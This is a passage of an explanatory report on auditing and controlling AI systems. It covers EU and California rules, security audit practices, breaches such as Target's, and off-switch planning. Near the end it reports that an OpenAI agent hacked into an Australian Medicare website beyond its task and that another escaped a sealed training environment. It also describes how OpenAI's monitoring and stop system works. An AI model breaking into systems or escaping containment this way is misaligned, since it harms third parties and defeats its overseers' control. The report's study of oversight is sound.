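The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, warned about several of these weaknesses while the Act was still a draft. The Commission had defended self-assessment, arguing that few people yet knew how to audit AI and that strong enforcement afterwards would make up for it. ICCL's *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act* (2022), a letter to the Commission, replied that the enforcement was weak and asked for four improvements.

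Legislators largely accepted one of ICCL's proposals, on powers of inspection. The draft Act gave market surveillance authorities weaker powers over AI than they had over other products. ICCL wanted them to be able to enter premises, inspect without notice, reverse-engineer systems and do some of this remotely. The final Act keeps the general product-safety powers in place and lets authorities inspect remotely.

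ICCL also doubted that authorities would have enough people to use such powers. The Commission had estimated that each country would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff. ICCL thought this was far too few and suggested a team of experts at EU level. The national authorities' late arrival suggests that ICCL was right to worry about capacity. The 2026 law strengthens EU-level enforcement by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model, and for AI inside very large online platforms. The office can enter premises, copy records, appoint independent auditors and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover. These powers don't cover the Irish credit score unless the company also makes its own general-purpose model.

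The draft Act gave the public no formal way to complain, but the final Act lets anyone do so. ICCL also wanted authorities to act on complaints within a set time and complainants to have standing in the case. The Act sets no such deadline and gives individuals no new right to take the provider to court. Consumer organisations have a better chance of doing so, because a separate EU directive lets approved groups sue on behalf of many people at once.

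ICCL got very little of what it wanted on self-assessment, which matters most for audits. Providers still assess most high-risk systems themselves. ICCL had asked for every AI provider to appear in a public database, but registration mainly covers high-risk systems and those that a provider has decided to exempt from the high-risk category. The 2026 law shortened the entries for the exempt systems. ICCL had also objected that the wording about a causal link could let a provider avoid reporting an incident by blaming something other than its own system, but that wording remains. It also wanted reports of near misses so that other companies could learn from them, but the European Commission confirms in its draft guidance that the Act requires reports only of serious incidents.

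### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU already requires outside audits of large online services. The Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms, applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the risks their services create, including actual and foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, and take measures to reduce those risks. Article 37 also requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

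The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises. The auditor then gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion is negative or comes with comments, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. It must later publish the report, with confidential material removed. New York's hiring law includes no similar duty to respond.

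The DSA also deals with some of the conflicts of interest discussed earlier. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. In the 12 months before the audit, the auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the matters being audited. An auditor also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, and accounting firms such as EY and KPMG have done much of the auditing so far.

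The bigger weakness is the standard that auditors apply. A DSA auditor checks whether the platform met its legal duties, such as assessing risks diligently and taking reasonable measures. The DSA has no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same measures against hate speech were reasonable. A platform could also get a positive opinion for a thorough risk assessment even if no one had counted how many users lost their accounts unfairly, which is where an audit of effects would start.

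The AI Act and the DSA now overlap. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the European Union treats the DSA's risk assessments and audits as the first step in examining it. The yearly outside audit will therefore cover a chatbot inside a social network, but not a score that lenders use to decide who gets a mortgage. Authorities may use information they obtain under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so a company could object to an AI Act investigator using confidential evidence from a DSA case.

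The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, ordering X to pay 120 million euros. It objected to how X sold its blue "verified" badges, to gaps in its public record of advertisements, and to the obstacles X created for researchers seeking public data. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023, about a year before platforms published their first DSA audits, so the audits can't have prompted it, though investigators may have found them useful later. The DSA also gives outside researchers a legal right to some platform data, which could turn out to matter more than the audits. The AI Act gives researchers no such right for credit scores or hiring software.

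In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation into X, over whether it had properly assessed and limited the risks of adding the chatbot Grok to its platform, including sexualised images of real people. The AI Act has since gained a ban aimed at the same kind of harm. From 2 December 2026, nobody may market an AI system in the EU that foreseeably produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards against doing so. Legislators adopted this ex ante rule in response to what people had already done with systems in use. Developers may still train systems that can make such images, but they need the safeguards before release and must correct misuse that they observe or hear about afterwards.

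## What can AI audits learn from cybersecurity audits?

Under EU law, a regulator will test a credit score only after somebody suspects a problem with it. AI auditors have good reason to borrow from computer security, where companies routinely pay outsiders to examine working systems that nobody has complained about. But "security audit" can mean at least six practices, from reading a company's policies to spending three months trying to break into a bank. The software company that sells the welfare fraud score might undergo several of them, because it stores claimants' files from dozens of cities.

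### Attestations and certificates

Before a city buys the score, its purchasing department will probably ask for a SOC 2 report. This is an *attestation*, an outside auditor's signed statement that the controls a company describes exist or work. A control is a measure for preventing or catching a problem, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, an accounting firm checks whether the controls worked over several months. It might pick 25 former employees, look up when each account closed, and report that three stayed open for a month.

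ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body examines whether a company identifies its risks, makes people responsible for them and reviews its own work. Customers usually see only the certificate, which contains less information than a SOC 2 report.

An equivalent check for rights would cover the welfare office's procedures and could miss the gap in wrongful freezes. Much of the Netherlands Court of Audit's work on nine algorithms also covered procedures.

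But an attestation can cover any control, including a more useful one. The office could require someone to compare wrongful freezes by country of birth every month and report any gap above 2 points to the director. An auditor could test that rule in much the same way as the rule about closing accounts.

### The payment-card standard

Shops that accept cards have to meet PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Its rules are fairly specific. Anyone who connects to the payment network remotely, for example, must prove their identity in two ways, such as a password and a code from a phone. Large merchants undergo an assessment, while small ones generally assess themselves with a questionnaire.

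Card companies and banks enforce the standard through their contracts, and a shop that can't take cards will lose many customers. Whoever pays for AI systems could use similar leverage. For example, a national government that funds local benefits might refuse to fund an office whose scoring system wrongly freezes payments for more than 1 percent of honest claimants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that governments include audit requirements in their purchasing rules, although it focuses on frontier AI companies rather than welfare software.

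### Attacks with permission

Before a penetration test, the company tells its testers which systems they may attack and what they mustn't do, such as deleting data. The testers look for a way in, and their report describes each weakness, how serious it is and how to reproduce it. New York's financial regulator requires firms to run these tests periodically, according to Protiviti's *The NYDFS Part 500 cybersecurity audit requirement* (2025).

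Testers who break into a company's systems can show it the files they reached, which makes the result hard to dispute. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the systems are secure, since a real attacker might have more time or a better idea.

Paired test applications are a little like penetration tests, but they usually vary one detail and measure an average. A tester who thought like an attacker would look for the worst case. For the fraud score, the tester might invent hundreds of honest claimants and keep changing their details until some combination, such as a shared flat, two recent moves and a foreign surname, always led to a freeze. That would prove the system can wrongly freeze such a person's payments. Auditors would need case records to find out how many real claimants fit the description.

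European banks undergo a harder version of these tests. The EU's central banks published a common method, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, DORA, an EU law on digital resilience in finance, has required similar tests at financial companies that the authorities select. Intelligence specialists first work out who would plausibly attack the bank, and how. Testers then imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its security staff have to respond as they would to a real attack.

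A welfare office could test its whole process this way. The auditor would gather intelligence from appeals, complaints and legal aid lawyers, then send invented claimants through the real office without telling the caseworkers. The auditor would record whether the letter gave a reason, whether anyone answered the phone, and how long the money took to come back. The New York State Comptroller did a small version of this with test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools. Someone senior would have to authorise the invented claims, because making them without permission would probably be fraud.

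### Reports from outsiders

In *coordinated disclosure*, anyone who finds a flaw can report it privately to the developer, without having been hired to look for it. The developer then gets time to fix it, often 90 days, before the finder publishes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes about 30 years of this practice. American civilian agencies must have a policy for receiving such reports, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a process for them. A public catalogue gives each known vulnerability a number, which helps customers find out whether it affects them. Some companies also pay for reports through *bug bounties* and publish a list of the flaws that qualify.

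A few organizations have offered bounties for finding bias. Twitter offered one for its picture-cropping algorithm, and QueerInAI ran one on bias against queer people. Taking part requires some technical skill and access to the system, and a claimant with a frozen payment may have neither. The closest counterpart for her is probably a legal aid clinic that notices a pattern and reports it to the office, which must then respond by a deadline.

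| Practice | Who examines the system | How often | What follows a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 attestation | Accounting firm | Usually every year | Customers decide whether to buy |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Certification body | Every three years, with smaller yearly checks | The company corrects serious failures or loses the certificate |
| PCI DSS assessment | Qualified assessor or the company itself | Every year, often with quarterly scans | The company fixes the problem or risks penalties |
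| Penetration test | Usually hired testers | Often every year and after big changes | The company repairs the weakness and the testers try again |
| DORA test | Intelligence specialists and testers | Normally at least every three years | The bank gives the authorities a plan for repairs |
| Disclosure and bounties | Anyone who finds a flaw | At any time | The developer gets time to fix it before publication |

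### The Target breach

The American retailer Target passed its payment-card security assessment in September 2013, as its finance chief, John Mulligan, later told the Senate. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) describes the breach that followed, drawing mostly on press reports and expert analyses. Thieves used infected emails to steal a password from a refrigeration contractor with remote access to Target's network. They reportedly got in on 12 November and had installed their software on most of the cash registers by the end of the month. They took the details of 40 million cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

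Target's security software sent urgent alerts when the thieves installed tools to move the data out, but the security team didn't react. Executives learned of the breach on 12 December, when the Justice Department contacted them.

Days after the breach, Target hired Verizon testers to probe its networks. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), which obtained their confidential report, wrote that nothing would have stopped an intruder inside the network from reaching every cash register in every store. Within about three months, an assessor had passed Target on the payment card standard and the testers had found this weakness.

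The contractor probably connected through a billing system that wasn't technically part of the payment network. The rule requiring two proofs of identity applied to the payment network, and Target rarely asked minor contractors for a second proof. An audit that covers only the fraud score could miss the automatic freeze in the same way.

The result was also two months old by the time of the attack. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They would attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically when any condition no longer held. A finding that the welfare office's gap was below 2 points could lapse the day management lowered the threshold from 80 to 60.

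### Do security audits prevent breaches?

Digital Transactions, a trade publication on payments, described a growing list of retailers and payment processors that, like Target, had passed their yearly card inspection and reported a breach less than a year later. Target said in government filings that it expected investigators to find it non-compliant after all, because they nearly always reach that conclusion after a breach. If every breach counts as proof that the company wasn't compliant, then by definition compliant companies never have breaches, which makes the standard very hard to prove wrong.

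But cases like these can't show whether the audits work. Suppose 1,000 certified companies have 20 breaches a year between them, and 1,000 similar companies without certificates have 40. Certification might have halved the risk, even if all 20 breaches at certified companies made the news. Or it might have done nothing, if careful companies are simply more likely to get certified. Separating the two explanations would require breach rates for the same companies before and after certification, or a trial that assigned inspections at random.

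After the Target breach, outsiders could not calculate even simple rates because the card companies kept secret their lists of who had assessed which merchant. A regulator of AI audits could avoid this problem by publishing which systems passed and which of those were later found to have harmed people.

### The Delve allegations

An attestation is only useful if the auditor actually did the audit. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the startup of that name had faked compliance on a large scale. Delve sold software that used AI to help companies get SOC 2 reports and similar documents quickly, and investors had valued it at $300 million. According to the allegations, it fabricated evidence that clients' controls existed, drafted the auditors' conclusions, and sent clients to audit firms that signed without checking.

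Delve disputed the claims and attributed similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could well explain identical wording, but they wouldn't explain evidence of tests that nobody ran, which is the more serious allegation.

If the allegations are true, many of Delve's clients may have unknowingly shown false reports to their own customers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that the companies that relied on the documents may bear the liability. Clarence Chio, who runs the software company Coverbase, says a SOC 2 report reassures business customers enough that they stop asking questions. A city that bought a fraud score with a "rights attestation" might stop asking questions too.

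Spot checks would make this kind of fraud risky. Suppose an audit firm signs 100 reports a year and invents the evidence for 30 of them. If a regulator picks ten reports at random and repeats the work, it has a 98 percent chance of picking at least one of the fakes. To check an audit of effects, the regulator would take the decision records directly from the office's database and recalculate the rates, which shouldn't take long if the records are in order.

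Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to tell readers how much an auditor of frontier AI relied on the company's word. They don't think the top two are feasible yet, and only the highest would let the auditor rule out serious deception by the company. A fraud score with complete case records should be much easier to check than a frontier AI company.

### Where the comparison fails

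Target had good reason to want someone to find its security weaknesses. The company calculated that its data breach had cost it $248 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*. A welfare office has less to gain from a tough test, because when it wrongly freezes payments, it is mostly other people who lose money.

An AI system that harms people's rights may also have no technical fault. The vulnerability catalogue covers weaknesses that damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A fraud score that freezes foreigners' payments more often than other people's might run all year without leaking data, corrupting data or failing, and the developer could correctly say that it does what the city ordered. Cattell and colleagues note that many important reports of bias don't fit the catalogue's definition.

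One break-in is enough to prove a security flaw, but auditors can learn very little about a model from one wrong decision. Everybody expects a spam filter to miss some spam, so Cattell and colleagues see little value in a report of a single miss. A report on an easy way to get past the filter every time would be much more useful.

This is a problem for people who see only part of the data. Suppose a legal aid clinic reports 40 wrongful freezes, 36 of them against foreign-born claimants. The office could correctly reply that these cases prove nothing about bias, because nine in ten of the clinic's clients are foreign-born. The office's own records could still contain the figures of 4 and 11 percent.

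Programmers can often fix a security vulnerability by changing some code, and the tester then repeats the attack to check the fix. An unfair model may instead need retraining or a different outcome to predict, as the health-care score did, and closing one gap can open another, as Chouldechova found with COMPAS. Checking the repair also requires new decisions. The smaller hiring company described earlier, with 140 applicants, would need about 730 to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point gap. If it gets 140 a year, the retest will take about five years.

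Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days so that the developer can fix it before criminals exploit it. This delay makes less sense for audit findings about rights, because hardly anyone could exploit the news that a score is biased against foreigners, and the office using the score would go on cutting people off in the meantime. It would be better to tell the affected people at once and allow a delay only where publication would expose personal data or help people cheat the system.

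Almost everyone agrees that thieves shouldn't have card numbers, but there is no such agreement about fairness. Somebody therefore has to choose a fairness norm before a security-style test can begin.

The comparison works best where there is an attacker. A job applicant might hide instructions to a language model in a résumé, or a criminal might try to steal claimants' files. Security testers could test for both with few changes to their methods.

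### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Cattell and colleagues try to adapt disclosure to problems that don't involve an attacker. They define a *flaw* as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of its design. Developers would publish a statement of what their system is for, how well it should perform and which problems they don't plan to fix. One of the paper's examples is a malware detector with a stated false positive rate of 0.001.

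A user who thought the system had broken these promises would submit sample inputs and outputs. The developer could accept the report, reject it or ask for more data, and the user could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could see confidential data that the user can't, which would solve the clinic's problem because the office would have to show the panel its full records. The system would also store the examples from each accepted report and rerun them periodically, in case a later version brought the flaw back.

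The weak point is that developers write the promises. A company could state that its fraud score predicts what investigators will find, and list "less accurate for recent migrants" among the problems it has no plans to fix. A report about foreign-born claimants would then be out of scope. Cattell and colleagues partly deal with this through a "common use" rule, which would bring widespread uses into scope even if the developer hadn't intended them. That rule wouldn't help here, because the developer did intend the score to be used to find fraud. The law should set at least some of the promises for consequential decisions.

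People who find flaws in AI systems often don't know where to report them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, which would matter to a caseworker afraid of losing her job. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to hadn't heard of some of the channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even though the same flaw can affect several companies' models.

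One approach, which draws on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, is a shared form for reporting every kind of flaw, including those without an attacker. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already harmed anyone and whether a malicious person could use it, and can then send the same machine-readable report to several developers, databases and security agencies at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar idea, in which coordination centres would route reports to subscribers. Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged with one of its Llama models.

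Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether their form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, universities and bug bounty companies, but none from a group that represents welfare claimants or job applicants. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it. A claimant whose payment is frozen knows none of this and may not know that there is a model. The form could still be very useful to the clinic's lawyers if the office had to tell them which system it used.

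### California's rules on security and on decisions

California's privacy regulator wrote rules on cybersecurity and automated decisions in a single package, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The package requires independent audits only for cybersecurity. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, calls it the first general state privacy law to require independent cybersecurity audits.

California's cybersecurity audits apply to companies that make at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Faegre Drinker's *Cybersecurity Audits Under the California Consumer Privacy Act* explains that they also apply to larger companies that process data on more than 250,000 people or households, or sensitive data on more than 50,000 people. A company that lets software make significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire, must carry out a *risk assessment*, a forecast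 of the harm and benefits.

| | Cybersecurity audit | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | A qualified, independent auditor from inside or outside the company | The company's own staff, who may consult outsiders |
| When | Every year, with the first due between April 2028 and April 2030 | Before the processing starts, or by the end of 2027 for existing uses |
| What the regulator routinely gets | A certification that the audit took place | The number of assessments, the types of data and an attestation |

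The audit dates depend on company revenue, and the largest companies go first, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

The auditor can be an employee, but the independence rules are reasonably strict. The accounting firm BDO notes that auditors may not examine activities they helped design or run. The most senior internal auditor must report to an executive who isn't directly responsible for cybersecurity. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the findings can't rest mainly on what managers say. An executive must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company didn't try to influence the auditor. However, the company doesn't have to send the regulator the report itself, according to Data Protection Report's *Getting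 Ready for California's New Cybersecurity Audit Requirements* (2026). It must keep the documents for at least five years.

Risk assessments have no similar protection for their independence. Employees whose job includes the processing must take part, which helps with gathering facts but means they judge their own work. The regulator also weakened the assessment requirements before adopting them. An earlier draft required companies to identify certain evaluations of their automated decision systems, along with related policies and training. In the final version, policies to prevent unlawful discrimination are only a safeguard that a company may consider. Companies still have to identify possible harms, including discrimination, but no longer have to document them in the assessment report. The regulator said it made many of these cuts to simplify implementation for businesses.

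The security rules also come closer to setting a standard. Jim Dempsey observes in *California adopts Cybersecurity Audit Rule, outlining 'reasonable' cybersecurity* that the regulator has in effect defined reasonable security by listing the practices an audit must consider. The regulator has given no equivalent definition of an acceptable gap between groups.

The regulator's examples of uses that need a risk assessment include software that reads emotions in videotaped job interviews and decides whom to hire with no human involved. If a company using this software holds enough personal data, an independent auditor will have to check every year how well it protects that data from theft, but the rules don't require anyone independent to check whether the software rejects more women than men.

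## What should happen when a deployed system is out of control?

A fault that starts in February can do a lot of damage before a yearly audit in December. An intervention plan, a rehearsed procedure for restricting or stopping a system, makes it possible to act before the audit.

A system can be out of control even when it does what its owner set it up to do, if it harms many people and nobody steps in. For years, Dutch officials could have switched off the childcare benefits algorithm at any time. An AI agent can also get out of control by doing things that nobody authorised. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent given the innocent task of researching medical spending hacked into an Australian government website to get data. A welfare office mostly needs someone willing to use the off switch. The developer of an agent also needs a switch that works within seconds and a way to notice what the agent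 has done.

### The signal and the person who acts on it

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts incident response plans from computer security to frontier AI models. It recommends that developers decide in advance what counts as an emergency, who can act on it, and what customers will use in the meantime. Most of this advice also applies to a welfare office that uses an AI system.

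The plan starts with a signal, which is a measurement with a limit set in advance. Suppose the welfare office normally freezes 60 payments a week, and the duty manager has to act if the number doubles. Chance alone would practically never produce 120 freezes, but a fault that raised the usual number to 100 would probably go unnoticed for months. A limit of 84 would very likely catch that fault in its first week, and chance would set it off only about once in ten years. Real counts vary more than this, because caseworkers process files in batches and rents change in January, so the office should set the limit from its own past figures.

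A weekly total also doesn't show whose payments the office froze, so the office needs other signals, such as the share of appeals that claimants win, or three similar complaints from a legal aid clinic in one month. Each extra signal brings more false alarms, and O'Brien and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue", in which staff get so many warnings that they stop reacting.

Somebody on duty must then have the authority to act without a meeting. O'Brien and colleagues describe the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line trigger a pause. Amazon gave its customer service agents a similar power to pull a product from sale. The welfare office could let any caseworker suspend automatic freezes for 24 hours, and let the director extend or end the suspension. If a caseworker used this power carelessly, the office would lose a day of fraud detection, which is a small harm compared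 with wrongly cutting off dozens of people.

Fear of blame can make people hesitate to take a system offline. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, government guidance for large organisations, recommends naming one executive who is accountable for AI risks. It also advises boards to accept in advance that public services will sometimes go offline briefly for urgent repairs. A duty manager who knows the board has agreed to this can take a service offline with less fear of losing their job.

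Some systems fail too fast for a person to respond. O'Brien and colleagues propose automating the response when the threat is well understood and the threshold is clear, and keeping a manual trigger for unforeseen emergencies.

### From a small restriction to a full stop

The mildest action that ends the harm is usually the best one. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of correction, from blocking certain users to shutting the model down. Their list translates fairly easily into actions for a fraud score or an agent:

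| Action | Fraud score | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limit users | Only two experienced caseworkers see the scores | Only approved customers keep access |
| Slow the system down | At most 20 freezes a week | A cap on actions per hour |
| Remove a function | No automatic freezes | The agent can read web pages but can't send or buy anything |
| Roll back | Last year's model, or the old threshold of 80 | The previous model |
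| Stop | Caseworkers pick files at random | The developer blocks all output |

Removing the automatic freeze from the fraud score system would end most of the harm immediately, and caseworkers could still use the scores. An agent that has started attacking other computers should probably be shut down completely.

A system becomes harder to stop once people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for other companies to build much on it. O'Brien and colleagues worried that developers would be slower to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses used, particularly if those businesses could switch to a less cautious competitor.

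### When stopping also hurts

If the welfare office switches off its fraud score, it will miss some fraud, but claimants will still get paid. Switching off the software that calculates and sends the payments would leave 50,000 people without money.

Suppose an update makes this software underpay 3,000 claimants. If the office leaves it running, those people will get too little money, but stopping all payments would leave every claimant with nothing. The office could instead pay each claimant what they received last month. That amount would be wrong only for people whose circumstances had changed, perhaps 1,500, and many of those errors would be small. So the best response in this case is to stop the calculation but keep the payments going.

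The office can do this only if it has prepared. It needs a copy of last month's payment file stored outside the faulty system, a bank that will accept the file, and legal authority to pay estimated amounts. It also has to decide what to do about overpayments. The Dutch scandal showed that a sudden demand for the whole sum can ruin a family, so the plan could rule out such demands when the office made the error.

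New claimants have no payment from last month to repeat. If 500 people apply each week and the office can spare five caseworkers, who can each process 40 claims a week by hand, then 300 claims will go unprocessed every week. After a month, 1,200 people will be waiting. If the plan were only to "revert to manual processing", the office would not notice this problem until it happened. The office could train more staff, borrow some from another city, or make provisional payments to everyone who passes a quick check of identity and rent.

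O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree with customers in safety-critical work on substitutes to use if the AI system becomes unavailable, and write them into contracts. The substitute might be an older model, ordinary software or a person. A hospital can't fall back on the people who used to do the job if it has dismissed them.

### Evidence, notice and restarting

Before anyone repairs the system, somebody should copy the model, its settings and its logs. A rollback can overwrite all three, and an auditor would then struggle to establish what went wrong or whom it affected. The office can also use the copy to list everyone whose payment it has frozen since the system last worked properly.

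Without waiting for complaints, the office should write to everyone on that list to explain what happened, when the money will arrive and how to claim for losses such as late rent charges.

The plan should also set conditions for restarting the system, since managers under pressure to clear a backlog will want it back quickly. Drug trials offer a good model. O'Brien and colleagues recount that when a volunteer in a Covid vaccine trial fell ill, independent safety advisers investigated and recommended whether to restart the trial, keep it stopped or continue slowly with more testing. Regulators then reviewed the recommendation.

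The welfare office could run its repaired score on last year's files and compare the results by country of birth before the score affects any payments. Someone who isn't responsible for the backlog should approve the restart.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that its staff took 45 minutes to stop. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the market, reconstructed the morning's events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

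In the days before the failure, a technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges, but had missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a marker that used to switch Power Peg on. A later change had separated Power Peg from the counter that stopped it when an order was complete, so once it started buying or selling, it didn't stop. The eighth server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million for each minute the fault continued.

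Knight had plenty of signals that something was wrong. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior employees could see a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The firm knew how to build an automatic cut-off, because one of its trading groups had one for some of its strategies.

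Knight lacked a procedure for the people watching the system. Its technicians searched for the cause while the system went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg started up on those as well. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. If the losses built up evenly, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million.

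The seemingly cautious rollback made things much worse in this case because nobody had understood the fault. It's safer to disconnect a trading system first and look for the cause afterwards. A benefits office can't simply disconnect its system, because people still need to be paid, so it needs last month's payment file to work from.

None of this had shown up in Knight's paperwork. In its reviews, the firm mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering that the order system itself might malfunction. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the SEC's rule. A signed statement that a stop procedure exists could be just as unhelpful.

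### Why people rehearse

In a *tabletop exercise*, the people who would respond to an emergency talk through an invented one together. It takes an afternoon and is good for discovering that two managers each think the other has the authority to stop the system, or that the only person with the password is on holiday. Testing whether the off switch works requires a *live exercise*, in which staff use the real equipment. The welfare office, for example, might switch off its score one Tuesday every quarter and count how many files its caseworkers get through.

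Live exercises carry their own risks. In October 2011 Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend, using test data. One trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded with narrow fixes, including a new item on the checklist for such tests. The SEC criticised the firm for preventing only a repeat of the same error instead of asking what else could send out bad orders. An exercise should therefore end with a check that everything is back to normal, and somebody should be responsible for the wider lessons.

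O'Brien and colleagues recommend that staff practise for the most likely and the most serious emergencies, and for strange behaviour that fits no prepared scenario. Security agencies in the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) similarly tell organisations to test their response plans and train their teams before an incident, according to the Australian news site Cyber Daily. NCSC New Zealand's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* also lists reviewing incident, continuity and disaster plans as a step. This advice comes from people with a lot of experience, but it is not a measurement of how much time a rehearsal saves.

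There is firmer evidence that having an incident response plan doesn't make an agency ready to respond. The Australian National Audit Office reported that 82 percent of federal departments and similar bodies said they had such a plan. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that the office then examined two agencies closely, rated both agencies' arrangements as only partly effective, and found neither well placed to keep its services running or recover after a major breach. One was Services Australia, which pays government benefits and runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

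### The Medicare portal

Two years later, the OpenAI agent got into a Services Australia website that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords, or deleted anything.

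Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
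| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the website | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |

A faster off switch would not have shortened most of this delay, because OpenAI discovered the breach only when it went back over billions of training and evaluation runs, and then took about another month to tell the victim. For comparison, the EU AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it.

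OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 in the morning to an address for security tips from the public. The email sat there for almost 36 hours, although Services Australia has security analysts working around the clock. Both organisations could have avoided this delay with little effort. A tabletop exercise in which OpenAI had to reach a foreign government at night would probably have shown that nobody had the right phone number.

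The victim's plan also has to differ from the developer's. Services Australia couldn't have stopped the agent, which ran on somebody else's computers. It could only repair the website or take it offline, and only after it learned of the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A similar weakness in a website that held patient records could also have stayed open for 12 weeks.

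### OpenAI's 35 seconds

OpenAI had more trouble in September, when one of its agents got onto the internet from a sealed-off training environment. The company took 2.5 hours to stop it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to 20 September and reports that the company's kill switch failed.

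In November OpenAI described a new system for stopping its models. The system halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room* and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November).

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how OpenAI's Control Room system works. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a possible problem, it can warn staff or pause the job automatically, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room, which cancels the job's permission to get output from models. The computers that run the models check this permission each time a job requests more output, and reject the request if the permission has been cancelled. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because those computers briefly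 store earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to reduce it to almost nothing.

The system also *fails closed*, meaning the models stop if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it. This design is sensible for research on dangerous agents, where a false alarm wastes some computing time, but it would be terrible for benefit payments.

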